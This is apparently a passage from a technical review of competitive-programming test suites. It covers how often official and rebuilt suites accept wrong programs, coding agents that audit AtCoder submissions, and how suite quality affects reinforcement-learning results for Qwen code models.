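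The TPR of 68.1% for HardTests is hard to explain. Possible causes are stricter time limits in practice, wrong expected outputs or problems with the checkers. Cai and colleagues instead suggest that its tests concentrate too much on edge cases and so reject valid solutions, but this seems less likely because a correct program should pass any legal edge case if the expected output is right.

Even the ranking of the suites can change. HardTests has a slightly higher TNR than CodeContests+ 3x in the comparison by Cai and colleagues, but it is 6 to 9 points behind CodeContests+ in the one by Shi and colleagues. HardTests accepts far fewer of the 7B model's wrong programs than TACO does, but more of the wrong programs written by people.

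The measures don't convert into one another either. Precision changes with the share of correct programs in the pool. The agent's 95.2% is a share of known bugs and excludes slow programs. An average over programs gives the most weight to problems with the most submissions, while an average over problems weights every problem equally.

The studies also define "wrong" differently. He et al. use official tests and live verdicts. The CodeContests studies use old verdicts, and *Coding Agents as Test-Suite Auditors* uses agreement among accepted solutions for its new problems. When the judge's verdict is the standard, a suite loses points for catching a bug the judge missed.

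## Official hidden suites also accept wrong programs

Problem setters can overlook mistakes, and researchers have found programs on several judge sites that passed every official test but fail on legal inputs. Most accuracy scores for rebuilt suites are nevertheless based on the assumption that the original judge's verdicts are correct.

### Random inputs for half a million accepted programs

In *Who Judges the Judge*, Liu, Han and colleagues (2023) examined 541,552 solutions that had passed AtCoder's official tests, covering 939 problems. They found that 3,440 of the solutions (0.6%) were wrong, and that 43.4% of the problems had at least one wrong solution accepted.

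The same team explains the method in *TrickyBugs* (2024), which describes the resulting dataset:

1. For each problem, the researchers wrote a generator by hand. It drew every value at random from the range that the statement allows, and they used it to make 100 inputs.
2. They ran all the accepted programs for the problem on each input.
3. They took the most common output as the right answer and counted any program that printed something else as wrong.

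The researchers left out 48 problems with several valid answers. The votes were usually lopsided. For nine in ten of the inputs that exposed a bug in C++, more than 95% of the programs agreed on the output, and the researchers checked the closer votes by hand.

*LLM-Powered Test Case Generation for Detecting Bugs in Plausible Programs* (2024) gives an example from an AtCoder beginners' contest. The input is three whole numbers from 1 to 10, and the program must decide whether they are 5, 5 and 7 in some order. One program that passed the tests only checks whether they add up to 17, so it wrongly accepts 5, 4 and 8. Of the 1,000 possible inputs, 72 add up to 17 but aren't 5, 5 and 7 in some order. A random input therefore exposes the mistake about 7% of the time, and among a hundred random inputs, at least one almost always does.

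The problems in TrickyBugs have 28 official tests on average, and these suites did well on the usual measures of test quality. For 88.2% of the wrong programs, the official tests ran every line, and for 78.9% they took every branch in both directions. Running a line doesn't show that it is right for all values, which may be why code coverage was of little use to Ye and colleagues when they pruned their suites.

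TrickyBugs contains 3,043 wrong programs for 324 problems, about 400 fewer programs than the 2023 study reported. Liu and colleagues had changed the compiler settings and removed C++ programs that failed only because they read a variable before giving it a value. Such a program can work on AtCoder's machines but fail on others.

The 0.6% covers only bugs that ordinary random inputs can reveal. New discoveries had almost stopped by the 95th input, so more inputs of the same kind would have added little. Inputs designed to break programs might still have revealed more bugs.

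### Five agents and 20,375 accepted programs

In August 2026, *Coding Agents as Test-Suite Auditors*, whose Codeforces comparison appears in the previous section, tried designed inputs on 106 medium-difficulty problems from AtCoder's beginner contests. For each problem, the researchers took the first 200 accepted C++ submissions in CodeNet, or all of them if there were fewer, for a total of 20,375 programs.

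Five coding agents independently wrote tests, with up to 50 inputs per problem. Each agent saw only the problem statement and one accepted solution, not the official tests or the programs being examined, so it could not target a particular bug. The main results come from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, running GPT-5.4.

A program that failed one of these tests was only a suspect. To confirm a bug, the researchers used four checks:

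- **Expected output.** Eight accepted solutions with clearly different code ran on the input, and the majority output became the expected answer. The solution that the agent had seen was one of the eight, but it could not form a majority alone.
- **Disputes.** If there was reason to doubt the majority, a larger group of accepted programs voted, or a brute-force program worked out the answer.
- **Legality.** A validator had to accept the input. A model wrote each validator from the statement alone, without seeing the inputs it would later judge. Before use, the validator had to accept all the official inputs and reject an empty one.
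- **Repetition.** The program had to fail in the same way each time it ran on a fixed machine.

The researchers ignored programs that were merely slow, because they could not tell whether the setters had meant to allow them. For Codex, the checks reduced 746 suspects to 589:

| Step | Programs |
|---|---|
| Wrong on Codex's tests, but not on the official ones | 746 |
| Exceeded the time limit on an official test | −10 |
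| Did not fail consistently | −7 |
| The reference solutions were the outliers | −125 |
| Output differed only by rounding | −15 |
| Verified as wrong | 589 |

*Coding Agents as Test-Suite Auditors* checked each suspect by running 80 accepted programs for the same problem on the input, and withdrew the 125 accusations where most of them matched the suspect's output. Of these, 123 came from a single problem, where the suspects had disagreed with the eight reference solutions. A second vote among all 200 sampled programs gave the same result. Most of the eight references evidently contained the same mistake, although AtCoder had accepted all of them. Without the 80-program vote, this problem alone would have supplied about a sixth of the findings.

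The 589 programs make up 2.9% of the sample and come from 74 of the 106 problems; 545 print a wrong answer and 44 crash. In one problem, the task is to find the length of the longest piece of a string that occurs twice without overlapping. For "aa" the answer is 1, but an accepted program prints 0 because it never counts a single repeated letter found in the first row of its table. Testing every very short string, as AutoCode does, would have caught the bug.

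A model sorted the bugs into types. The most common were missed special cases (97), incorrect greedy algorithms (73), off-by-one errors (64) and integer overflow (62). These numbers are rough, because a second model chose the same type for only 43% of a sample.

Several later checks support the total. A model wrote new solutions for the affected problems without seeing the expected outputs, and none of the expected outputs turned out to be wrong. On one problem, the new solution was based on the same misreading of the statement as the rejected programs, and brute force was needed to confirm the expected outputs.

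The other four agents each found between 514 and 597 wrong programs. All five agents together found 906, or 4.4% of the sample. A person checked 203 of these and overturned none, so with 95% confidence, less than about 2% of the programs judged wrong are actually correct.

The validators affected the combined total even more than Codex's. They removed 1,094 programs that had failed only on illegal inputs, leaving 906. In a related test, at most 3.8% of any agent's inputs were illegal, so a small share of illegal inputs can wrongly flag many programs.

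### Why the count is a minimum

More wrong programs probably remain in the sample. A program entered the count only if one of at most 50 inputs per agent exposed it, and no single agent found more than two thirds of the 906. The researchers also did not look for new evidence against the 1,094 programs they removed, some of which may have real bugs.

The share across all of AtCoder could still be higher or lower than 2.9%. The sample holds only 8.9% of the accepted C++ submissions to these problems, and it consists of the first ones on file rather than a random selection. The problems all come from one band of difficulty, and each has only one valid answer.

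The same caution applies to the gap between 2.9% and the 0.6% that Liu and colleagues found. Better inputs probably explain some of it, but the two studies also used different problems. The choice of programming language doesn't explain the gap, since TrickyBugs also includes about 0.6% of the C++ programs examined.

### Programs that AtCoder had rejected

On the AtCoder-rejected submissions from the previous section, no agent's suites were more than 1.7 percentage points behind the official ones. For Codex and Claude Code, the two agents chosen in advance for a formal test, the results ruled out a true average shortfall of more than two points per problem.

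The official suites were still stronger on their own than Codex's tests. They caught 1,136 rejected programs that Codex's tests missed, about 4% of the pool. This pool favours the official tests because it contains only programs that failed them, while the accepted programs could only show what the official tests missed. The 1,136 and the 589 therefore can't be compared directly, but they show that each set of tests catches bugs the other misses. A dataset builder who has the official tests should keep them and add more.

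### Attacking accepted programs one at a time

On the Universal Online Judge (UOJ), a Chinese site known for very hard problems, users can hack accepted programs long after a contest has ended by submitting test inputs meant to make them fail. The site checks each hack with a validator and an official solution. If the hack succeeds, UOJ adds it to the problem's tests and rejudges all full-score programs. Users have made more than 2,000 successful hacks.

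*Beyond Problem Solving* (Xu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) introduces UOJ-Bench, a benchmark built from this record. One part has 1,046 programs that passed the standard tests before a user broke them. Another has 5,060 programs that still had full marks with all earlier hacks included in the tests. Given many attempts at each, the open model GPT-OSS-120B broke more than 10% of the 5,060.

Like AtCoder's 2.9%, that figure is not a site-wide rate. The researchers deliberately took more programs from problems with many past hacks, where undiscovered bugs were more likely. They also counted programs that ran too slowly. The failures were spread unevenly, and only about 20 problems had more than 10% of their programs broken.

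Such attacks have become cheaper since Xu, Zhou and colleagues concluded that they cost too much for routine use. They estimated that thousands of attempts cost about $1 per program, or $100,000 a year for UOJ's 100,000 submissions, while ordinary judging costs less than $500. In *Beyond the Verdict*, Deng, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a model called Arbiter to judge one program at a time and write an input that breaks it. Arbiter broke 51% of the 1,046 hacked programs in a single try. Its output costs $0.0045 per program, or about $450 for a year of UOJ submissions, excluding the cost of running its tools. GPT-5.5 broke 77% at about $0.29 per program.

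The AtCoder agents instead do their work once per problem. Codex typically spent 13 minutes on a problem, and its tests can then judge any number of programs.

### When official verdicts serve as labels

The AtCoder findings suggest roughly how much measured TPR a suite can lose by catching bugs that the judge missed. If 2.9% of the programs labelled correct are wrong, a perfect rebuilt suite rejects all of them and has a measured TPR of 97.1%, while a weaker suite that misses all these bugs scores 100%.

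An average loss of three points is small compared with the shortfalls of many rebuilt suites. The final CodeContests-O suites, for example, have a TPR of 89.4%. Wrong labels would explain most of that 10.6-point shortfall only if they were much more common on Codeforces than in the AtCoder sample.

The effect can be far larger on individual problems. The 589 programs form 578 groups of near-identical code, and one problem accounts for 15.2% of the groups. That is about 88 wrong programs from a sample of at most 200, so a perfect suite would seem to reject at least 44% of the correct programs for this problem. The refinement loop in CodeContests-O would then tend to weaken or remove the tests that exposed the bugs. Chambon and colleagues' cleaning rules would either delete those tests or drop the problem.

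*Coding Agents as Test-Suite Auditors* makes this criticism of CodeContests-O directly, but the same thing can happen without any tuning. AlphaCode's rule that 30 programs must agree is one example. If 2.9% of the programs labelled correct were wrong and the errors were spread evenly over problems, the chance of at least one wrong program among the 30 would be

1 − 0.971^30 ≈ 59%.

The rule then discards every input that exposes that program's bug, and a model that makes the same mistake in training can earn the full reward. In practice the errors cluster, so fewer problems are affected, but an affected problem can have several wrong programs among its 30. A majority vote would keep these inputs as long as most of the programs were right.

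Newer systems depend on official verdicts to different degrees. In *Solvita*, the agent that builds the tests receives a bonus or a penalty based on an outside judge's verdict, so it can still receive the bonus when the judge misses a bug. Another agent can attack programs that the judge would accept, but confirming that it has found a bug requires other accepted solutions and a manual check. Arbiter also learns from official verdicts, but Deng and colleagues add 0.10 to its reward for a legal input that breaks an accepted program, so it gets a higher reward for proving a bug than for agreeing with the judge. They describe two cases where it broke programs that had passed the official USACO tests, and they count any such program as wrong when they score Arbiter.

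One failed test is not enough to safely change a program's label. On the AtCoder problem where the eight reference solutions were wrong, a builder who trusted them would have relabelled 123 programs that agreed with most other accepted solutions.

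## What stronger suites change in trained models

Seven of the teams that built suites also used them to train language models. Each team trained copies of the same model with reinforcement learning, changing only the source of the rewards, and compared the copies on a benchmark. Every team reports a gain from its own suite, usually of two or three percentage points. The gains tend to be smaller when another team makes the comparison.

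| Study | Starting model | Team's own suite | Best competing suite | Lead in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| He and colleagues | Qwen3-4B | HardTests | TACO | 2.5 |
| Fu and colleagues | Qwen3-4B | Klear-CodeTest | TACO | 1.8 |
| Shi and colleagues | Qwen3-4B | CodeContests+ with hacks | CodeContests+ | 2.8 |
| Wang and colleagues | Qwen2.5-32B | CodeContests+ | CodeContests | 0.7 to 2.6 |
| Cai and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B | CodeContests-O | CodeContests+ 5x | 5.0 |
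| Zhang and colleagues | Qwen3-32B | RobustTests | CodeContests-O | 2.2 |

The seventh team, Ye and colleagues, reports a gain averaged over several benchmarks. All the models belong to Alibaba's open Qwen family, and the number before the "B" in a model's name is its size in billions of parameters.

The scores in the table are pass@1 on LiveCodeBench, the chance that a single attempt at a problem passes the benchmark's tests. Pass@10 is the share of problems solved in at least one of ten attempts. The teams that state their reward rule used all-or-nothing rewards, except that Zhang and colleagues gave partial credit when they used their own suite. Wang and colleagues gave failing programs −1 instead of 0, but this doesn't change the advantages.

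### Two trials against TACO's tests

He et al. trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO to write C++ programs, using about 5,000 problems that have suites in both HardTests and TACO. They kept the version from the first 100 training steps that had the highest validation reward and tested it on 105 LiveCodeBench problems.

| Qwen3-4B | pass@1 | pass@10 |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 38.48% | 56.19% |
| Trained on TACO's tests | 36.95% | 57.14% |
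| Trained on HardTests | 39.42% | 64.76% |

On the 105 problems, training with HardTests raised pass@1 over the untrained model by the equivalent of about one problem. It raised pass@10 much more, from the equivalent of 59 problems to 68, while training with TACO raised it only to 60. Both HardTests gains would make sense if the model learned to solve nine more problems in one attempt out of ten, since this would add 0.9 of a problem to pass@1. The training seems to have widened the range of problems that the model sometimes solves without making it much more reliable.

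HardTests' lead of eight problems over TACO in pass@10 could be luck, depending on how many problems each model solved that the other missed. If those counts are eight for HardTests and zero for TACO, luck is an unlikely explanation. If they are 14 and six, a difference at least this large would arise by chance about one time in nine.

The HardTests paper also points to a higher validation reward in the HardTests run. This is weak evidence if each run used its own suite for validation, because HardTests accepts more correct programs than TACO and could give the same programs a higher reward.

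Fu and colleagues trained the same model on TACO's tests and found that it improved. They used DAPO, a variant of GRPO that skips groups in which every program gets the same reward, and 16 tests per problem. These are the LiveCodeBench scores after 65 steps:

| Qwen3-4B | Easy | Medium | Hard | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 95.7% | 66.9% | 21.5% | 54.1% |
| Trained on TACO's tests | 98.5% | 69.7% | 26.0% | 57.3% |
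| Trained on Klear-CodeTest | 98.6% | 72.3% | 27.5% | 59.1% |

TACO's tests thus raised the score by 3.2 points in one experiment and lowered it by 1.5 in the other. One reason may be that Fu et al. first removed problems on which none of the model's programs passed, which eliminates suites that reject everything, while He et al. describe no such step. He et al. also trained for less time. If each of their batches held 32 problems, their 100 steps would not cover their 5,000 problems once, while Fu et al.'s 65 batches of 128 go through 3,000 problems almost three times.

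Klear-CodeTest's lead over TACO comes entirely from medium and hard problems, which would make sense if false positives matter least on easy problems, where most attempts are correct. But Fu and colleagues filtered the problems separately for each suite before keeping 3,000 for each run. The two runs may therefore have used different problems, which could explain some of the 1.8-point lead.

Ye and colleagues used GRPO to train four 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 models on problems from a version of TACO in which about 4,000 problems had five tests or fewer. They report that models trained on Themis's tests improved by 3–5% over the baseline across HumanEval, MBPP and LiveCodeBench, and matched models trained on human-written tests from judge sites.

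The match with human-written tests would be the more useful result, since scrapers rarely have such tests. But HumanEval and MBPP are easy, so equal results on them are weak evidence that Themis could replace official tests for hard contest problems.

### Fine-tuning on accepted programs

A suite can also be used to select examples for rejection sampling, a simpler kind of training. The model writes several solutions to each problem and is then trained to imitate the ones that pass the suite.

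He et al. sampled five solutions per problem from Qwen3-4B, including the model's reasoning. They kept 4,989 problems on which at least one solution passed HardTests and at least one failed. From these they made three training sets, each with one solution per problem, and fine-tuned the model on each set.

| Solutions in the training set | pass@1 | pass@10 |
|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 38.48% | 56.19% |
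| Failed HardTests | 34.00% | 54.92% |
| Picked at random | 32.75% | 57.14% |
| Passed HardTests | 36.00% | 60.00% |

Even fine-tuning on verified solutions lowered pass@1 by 2.5 points, though it raised pass@10 by 3.8 points. The fine-tuning process itself may have caused the drop, since the model trained on the same solutions 20 times. Training on verified solutions still gave better results than training on failed ones on both measures.

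The random set contains both passing and failing solutions, so the model trained on it should have a pass@1 between those of the other two. Instead it came last, 1.25 points below the model trained on failed solutions. This suggests that chance can move a result on this benchmark by more than a point, which is more than the model trained with HardTests in reinforcement learning gained over the untrained model.

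The experiment supports checking solutions before training on them. But HardTests supplied the verdicts for all three sets, so the experiment doesn't show that using a weaker suite would have led to worse examples.

### CodeContests and its successors

Wang and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B on examples of reasoning and then trained it with DAPO. The scores are averages over 15 attempts per problem.

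| Training suite | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeContests | 0.958 | 0.786 | 0.329 |
| CodeContests+ | 0.965 | 0.812 | 0.340 |

The improvement is small, given that more than 4,000 of the original suites reject nearly all correct programs. DAPO may have limited the harm from these suites by skipping groups in which every program fails.

It is unclear whether the two runs used the same problems. Wang and colleagues first write that they did, but later say that one run used the original CodeContests and the other used a filtered part of CodeContests+, in which every suite has a TPR and a TNR of at least 0.9. If the later account is correct, the filtering could have caused some of the improvement. Even if both runs used the filtered problems, the comparison favours CodeContests+, because only the CodeContests+ suites had to be accurate on those problems.

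Cai and colleagues compared six suites. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on worked solutions to Codeforces problems, which gave it a LiveCodeBench score of 25.05%, and then trained it with GRPO on each suite. The table lists the final scores alongside Youden's index, J, calculated from the rates they measured on old human submissions.

| Training suite | J | pass@1 after training |
|---|---|---|
| HardTests | 0.57 | 26.54% |
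| CodeContests | 0.67 | 27.10% |
| CodeContests+ 1x | 0.72 | 26.52% |
| CodeContests+ 5x | 0.73 | 29.61% |
| CodeContests+ 3x | 0.74 | 29.17% |
| CodeContests-O | 0.80 | 34.57% |

The 9.52% improvement reported in the CodeContests-O abstract is the gain in points over the model before reinforcement learning. The model trained on CodeContests-O scores 7.47 points higher than the one trained on the original CodeContests and 4.96 points higher than the one trained on CodeContests+ 5x.

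The starting model was weak. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, Alibaba's ready-made version, scores 29.33%, and four of the six training runs ended below that. The CodeContests-O run beats the ready-made version by 5.24 points overall but not on hard problems, where it scores 2.45% against 2.70%. Some of the improvement may therefore come from recovering ability that the fine-tuning had damaged.

Models trained with higher-J suites generally performed better, but not always. CodeContests+ 1x has a higher J than CodeContests but a slightly lower final score. The size of the gains also varies. J rises by 0.17 from HardTests to CodeContests+ 3x, and the score rises by 2.6 points. From CodeContests+ 3x to CodeContests-O, J rises by only 0.06, but the score rises by 5.4 points. Average accuracy alone probably doesn't explain this larger gain. The suites also catch different bugs, the datasets don't contain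 exactly the same problems, and luck may have played a part.

Shi and colleagues tested whether CodeHacker's attacks improve training. They trained Qwen3-4B with DAPO on Codeforces problems and evaluated it on 287 AtCoder problems from LiveCodeBench, so that the training and test problems came from different sites. Converted from percentages, the pass@1 results are:

| Problems solved | Easy (67) | Medium (68) | Hard (152) | All (287) |
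|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 61 | 43 | 18 | 122 |
| Trained on CodeContests+ | 63 | 40 | 23 | 126 |
| Trained on CodeContests+ with hacks | 63 | 45 | 26 | 134 |

The results are whole numbers of problems, which suggests one attempt per problem. If so, chance affects the totals a lot. The model trained on CodeContests+ solved 157 problems when given five attempts at each, 31 more than with one. A gap of that size would arise if the model had an even chance of solving about 66 of the problems on each attempt. In that case, repeating the single-attempt test would typically change the total by about four problems, and the difference between two such models by nearly six.

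The eight extra problems solved after training with the hacks are therefore encouraging but not conclusive, and the four extra after training with ordinary CodeContests+ could easily be luck. With five attempts, the model trained with hacks leads 163 to 157.

### One model trained on five suites

The results of these experiments are hard to compare because the models, training methods and benchmark problems differ. In August 2026, Zhang and colleagues published a comparison of five suites on one model, Qwen3-32B. They trained it using GRPO, with eight programs per problem, on about 3,300 CodeContests+ problems selected because the model solved them in 20% to 90% of attempts. Every suite had about 40 tests per problem.

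| Training suite | LiveCodeBench | Codeforces problems |
|---|---|---|
| Naive tests | 65.75 | 35.41 |
| HardTests | 65.25 | 35.65 |
| CodeContests+ | 65.41 | 35.56 |
| CodeContests-O | 66.21 | 36.43 |
| RobustTests, with partial credit | 68.39 | 38.50 |

Models trained with HardTests and CodeContests+, which use generators and validators, did no better on LiveCodeBench than models trained with naive tests. A language model wrote the naive tests directly, then corrected them using a reference solution. The lack of improvement is unexpected because such tests are usually small and should miss slow programs.

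There are several possible reasons. Qwen3-32B already solves many of these problems, so most passing programs may be correct even with a weak suite. The limit of 40 tests also removed more than half of the largest CodeContests+ suites. Zhang and colleagues reimplemented HardTests for these problems, and their version may be weaker than the original.

They give no score for Qwen3-32B before training, so training with the first four suites may not have improved it at all, or may even have made it slightly worse.

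Zhang and colleagues also tested the parts of RobustTests separately, using all-or-nothing rewards:

| Tests | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|
| CodeContests+ | 65.41 |
| CodeContests+, selected for variety | 66.91 |
| CodeContests+ and new tests, not selected for variety | 66.82 |
| CodeContests+ and new tests, selected for variety | 67.84 |

Selecting tests that catch different faulty programs gained 1.5 points without adding any new tests. Adding new tests without this selection gained about as much, and CodeContests-O's lead over CodeContests+ was smaller. Anyone who already has a large suite could try selection first, but it requires a pool of faulty programs.

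Zhang and colleagues propose a measure of this variety, Test case Space Polarization, to predict with little computation how useful a suite will be in training. They run the tests on known faulty programs, calculate the entropy of the results, and divide it by the number of programs. The entropy is zero if 40 tests all catch the same programs, and three bits if the tests are spread evenly over eight different patterns.

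RobustTests had the highest value on this measure, and the model trained with it performed best. But its selection step favors this same kind of variety, so a high value was almost guaranteed. Five suites are also too few to establish that the measure works in general.

### Partial credit

RobustTests scored 67.84 with all-or-nothing rewards and 68.39 with partial credit. Its tests account for 2.43 points of its lead over CodeContests+, and partial credit adds another 0.55.

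The partial-credit rule (1.1 for passing every test, −0.1 for passing none, otherwise a tenth of the fraction passed) matters most when no program in a group passes the whole suite. In the following invented group of eight, the correct program fails four illegal tests:

| Programs | Tests passed | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 correct | 36 of 40 | 0.09 | +1.36 |
| 3 wrong | 20 of 40 | 0.05 | +0.86 |
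| 4 wrong | 0 of 40 | −0.10 | −0.99 |

All-or-nothing rewards would all be zero here, so the model would learn nothing. With partial credit, the correct program gets the largest boost, but the three wrong programs that pass half the tests together get about two thirds of the total boost, even if they always print NO.

When a program passes every test, the rule behaves much like the usual one. If the four illegal tests were removed from the example and the other programs still passed the same fractions of tests, the correct program would have an advantage of +2.60, and the programs that pass half the tests would each have −0.15.

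GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which enlarges small differences in reward, so the exact size of the partial credit should not matter much. Zhang and colleagues found that results hardly changed when they varied the partial-credit factor of 0.1 between 0.05 and 0.20, but setting it to zero clearly lowered the scores.

They compared the two reward rules on three sets of tests:

| Tests | All-or-nothing | Partial credit | Gain |
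|---|---|---|---|
| RobustTests without its validator | 66.02 | 67.21 | 1.19 |
| CodeContests+ | 65.41 | 66.30 | 0.89 |
| RobustTests | 67.84 | 68.39 | 0.55 |

Partial credit helped most when illegal tests stayed in the suite, which supports the idea that partial credit protects correct programs from bad tests. But it also helped with CodeContests+, where nearly all the inputs are legal. There it may help by ranking programs on problems that none of them fully solves.

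Removing the illegal tests was still the better remedy. With all-or-nothing rewards, the validator added 1.82 points. On the Codeforces problems, partial credit added more than two points for CodeContests+ and for RobustTests without its validator, but only 0.03 for RobustTests with the validator.

### Results from other teams

Three of the suites have also appeared in experiments by other teams, usually with less success. The table gives the lead in LiveCodeBench points.

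| Suite | In its builders' experiment | In other teams' experiments |
|---|---|---|
| HardTests | 2.5 over TACO | −0.6 against CodeContests (Cai and colleagues), −0.5 against naive tests (Zhang and colleagues) |
| CodeContests+ | 0.7 to 2.6 over CodeContests | −0.6 to 2.5 against CodeContests, depending on the release (Cai and colleagues) |
| CodeContests-O | 5.0 over CodeContests+ 5x | 0.8 over CodeContests+ (Zhang and colleagues) |

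None of these is an exact repetition, because the models, problems and numbers of tests differ. But someone choosing a suite will usually have a different model too, so it matters that the leads don't carry over well. Published results may also skew positive, since a team has little reason to advertise a new suite that trained a worse model.

The published scores have no error bars from repeated training runs. Several teams averaged scores over many attempts per problem, which reduces the noise from testing a finished model but not from training it. Reinforcement learning depends on which programs the model happens to write during training, so two runs on the same suite will end with different scores.

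If repeating a run typically changes the score by one point, a two-point difference between two single runs would arise by chance about one time in six. Reliably detecting a real two-point difference would then take about five runs per suite. That many runs would take a lot of computing power (one run by Zhang and colleagues used 32 high-end graphics processors), but far less with a 4-billion-parameter model.

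The benchmark's own tests are another source of error. According to Fu and colleagues, LiveCodeBench has about 35 tests per problem, some crawled from the web and some generated by language models. If these tests accept a random 5% of wrong programs, a true difference of 5 points between two models would still be measured as 4.75. The error is more serious if the benchmark and the weaker training suite miss the same bugs. A model that has learned to write brute-force programs would then score well on both, which would hide the advantage of training on a suite that catches such programs.

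The accuracy scores in the previous sections also may not predict how well a test suite works for training. He and colleagues found that, on the hardest problems, CodeContests passed 11 times as many of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's wrong programs as HardTests did. But when Cai and colleagues trained another Qwen model of that size, HardTests gave a slightly worse result than CodeContests. Their setup may have put HardTests at a disadvantage, because its TPR was unusually low in their measurements.

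Old human submissions can't show which explanation is right. Audits like those Moya and colleagues describe, repeated at several stages of training, would be a more direct check.
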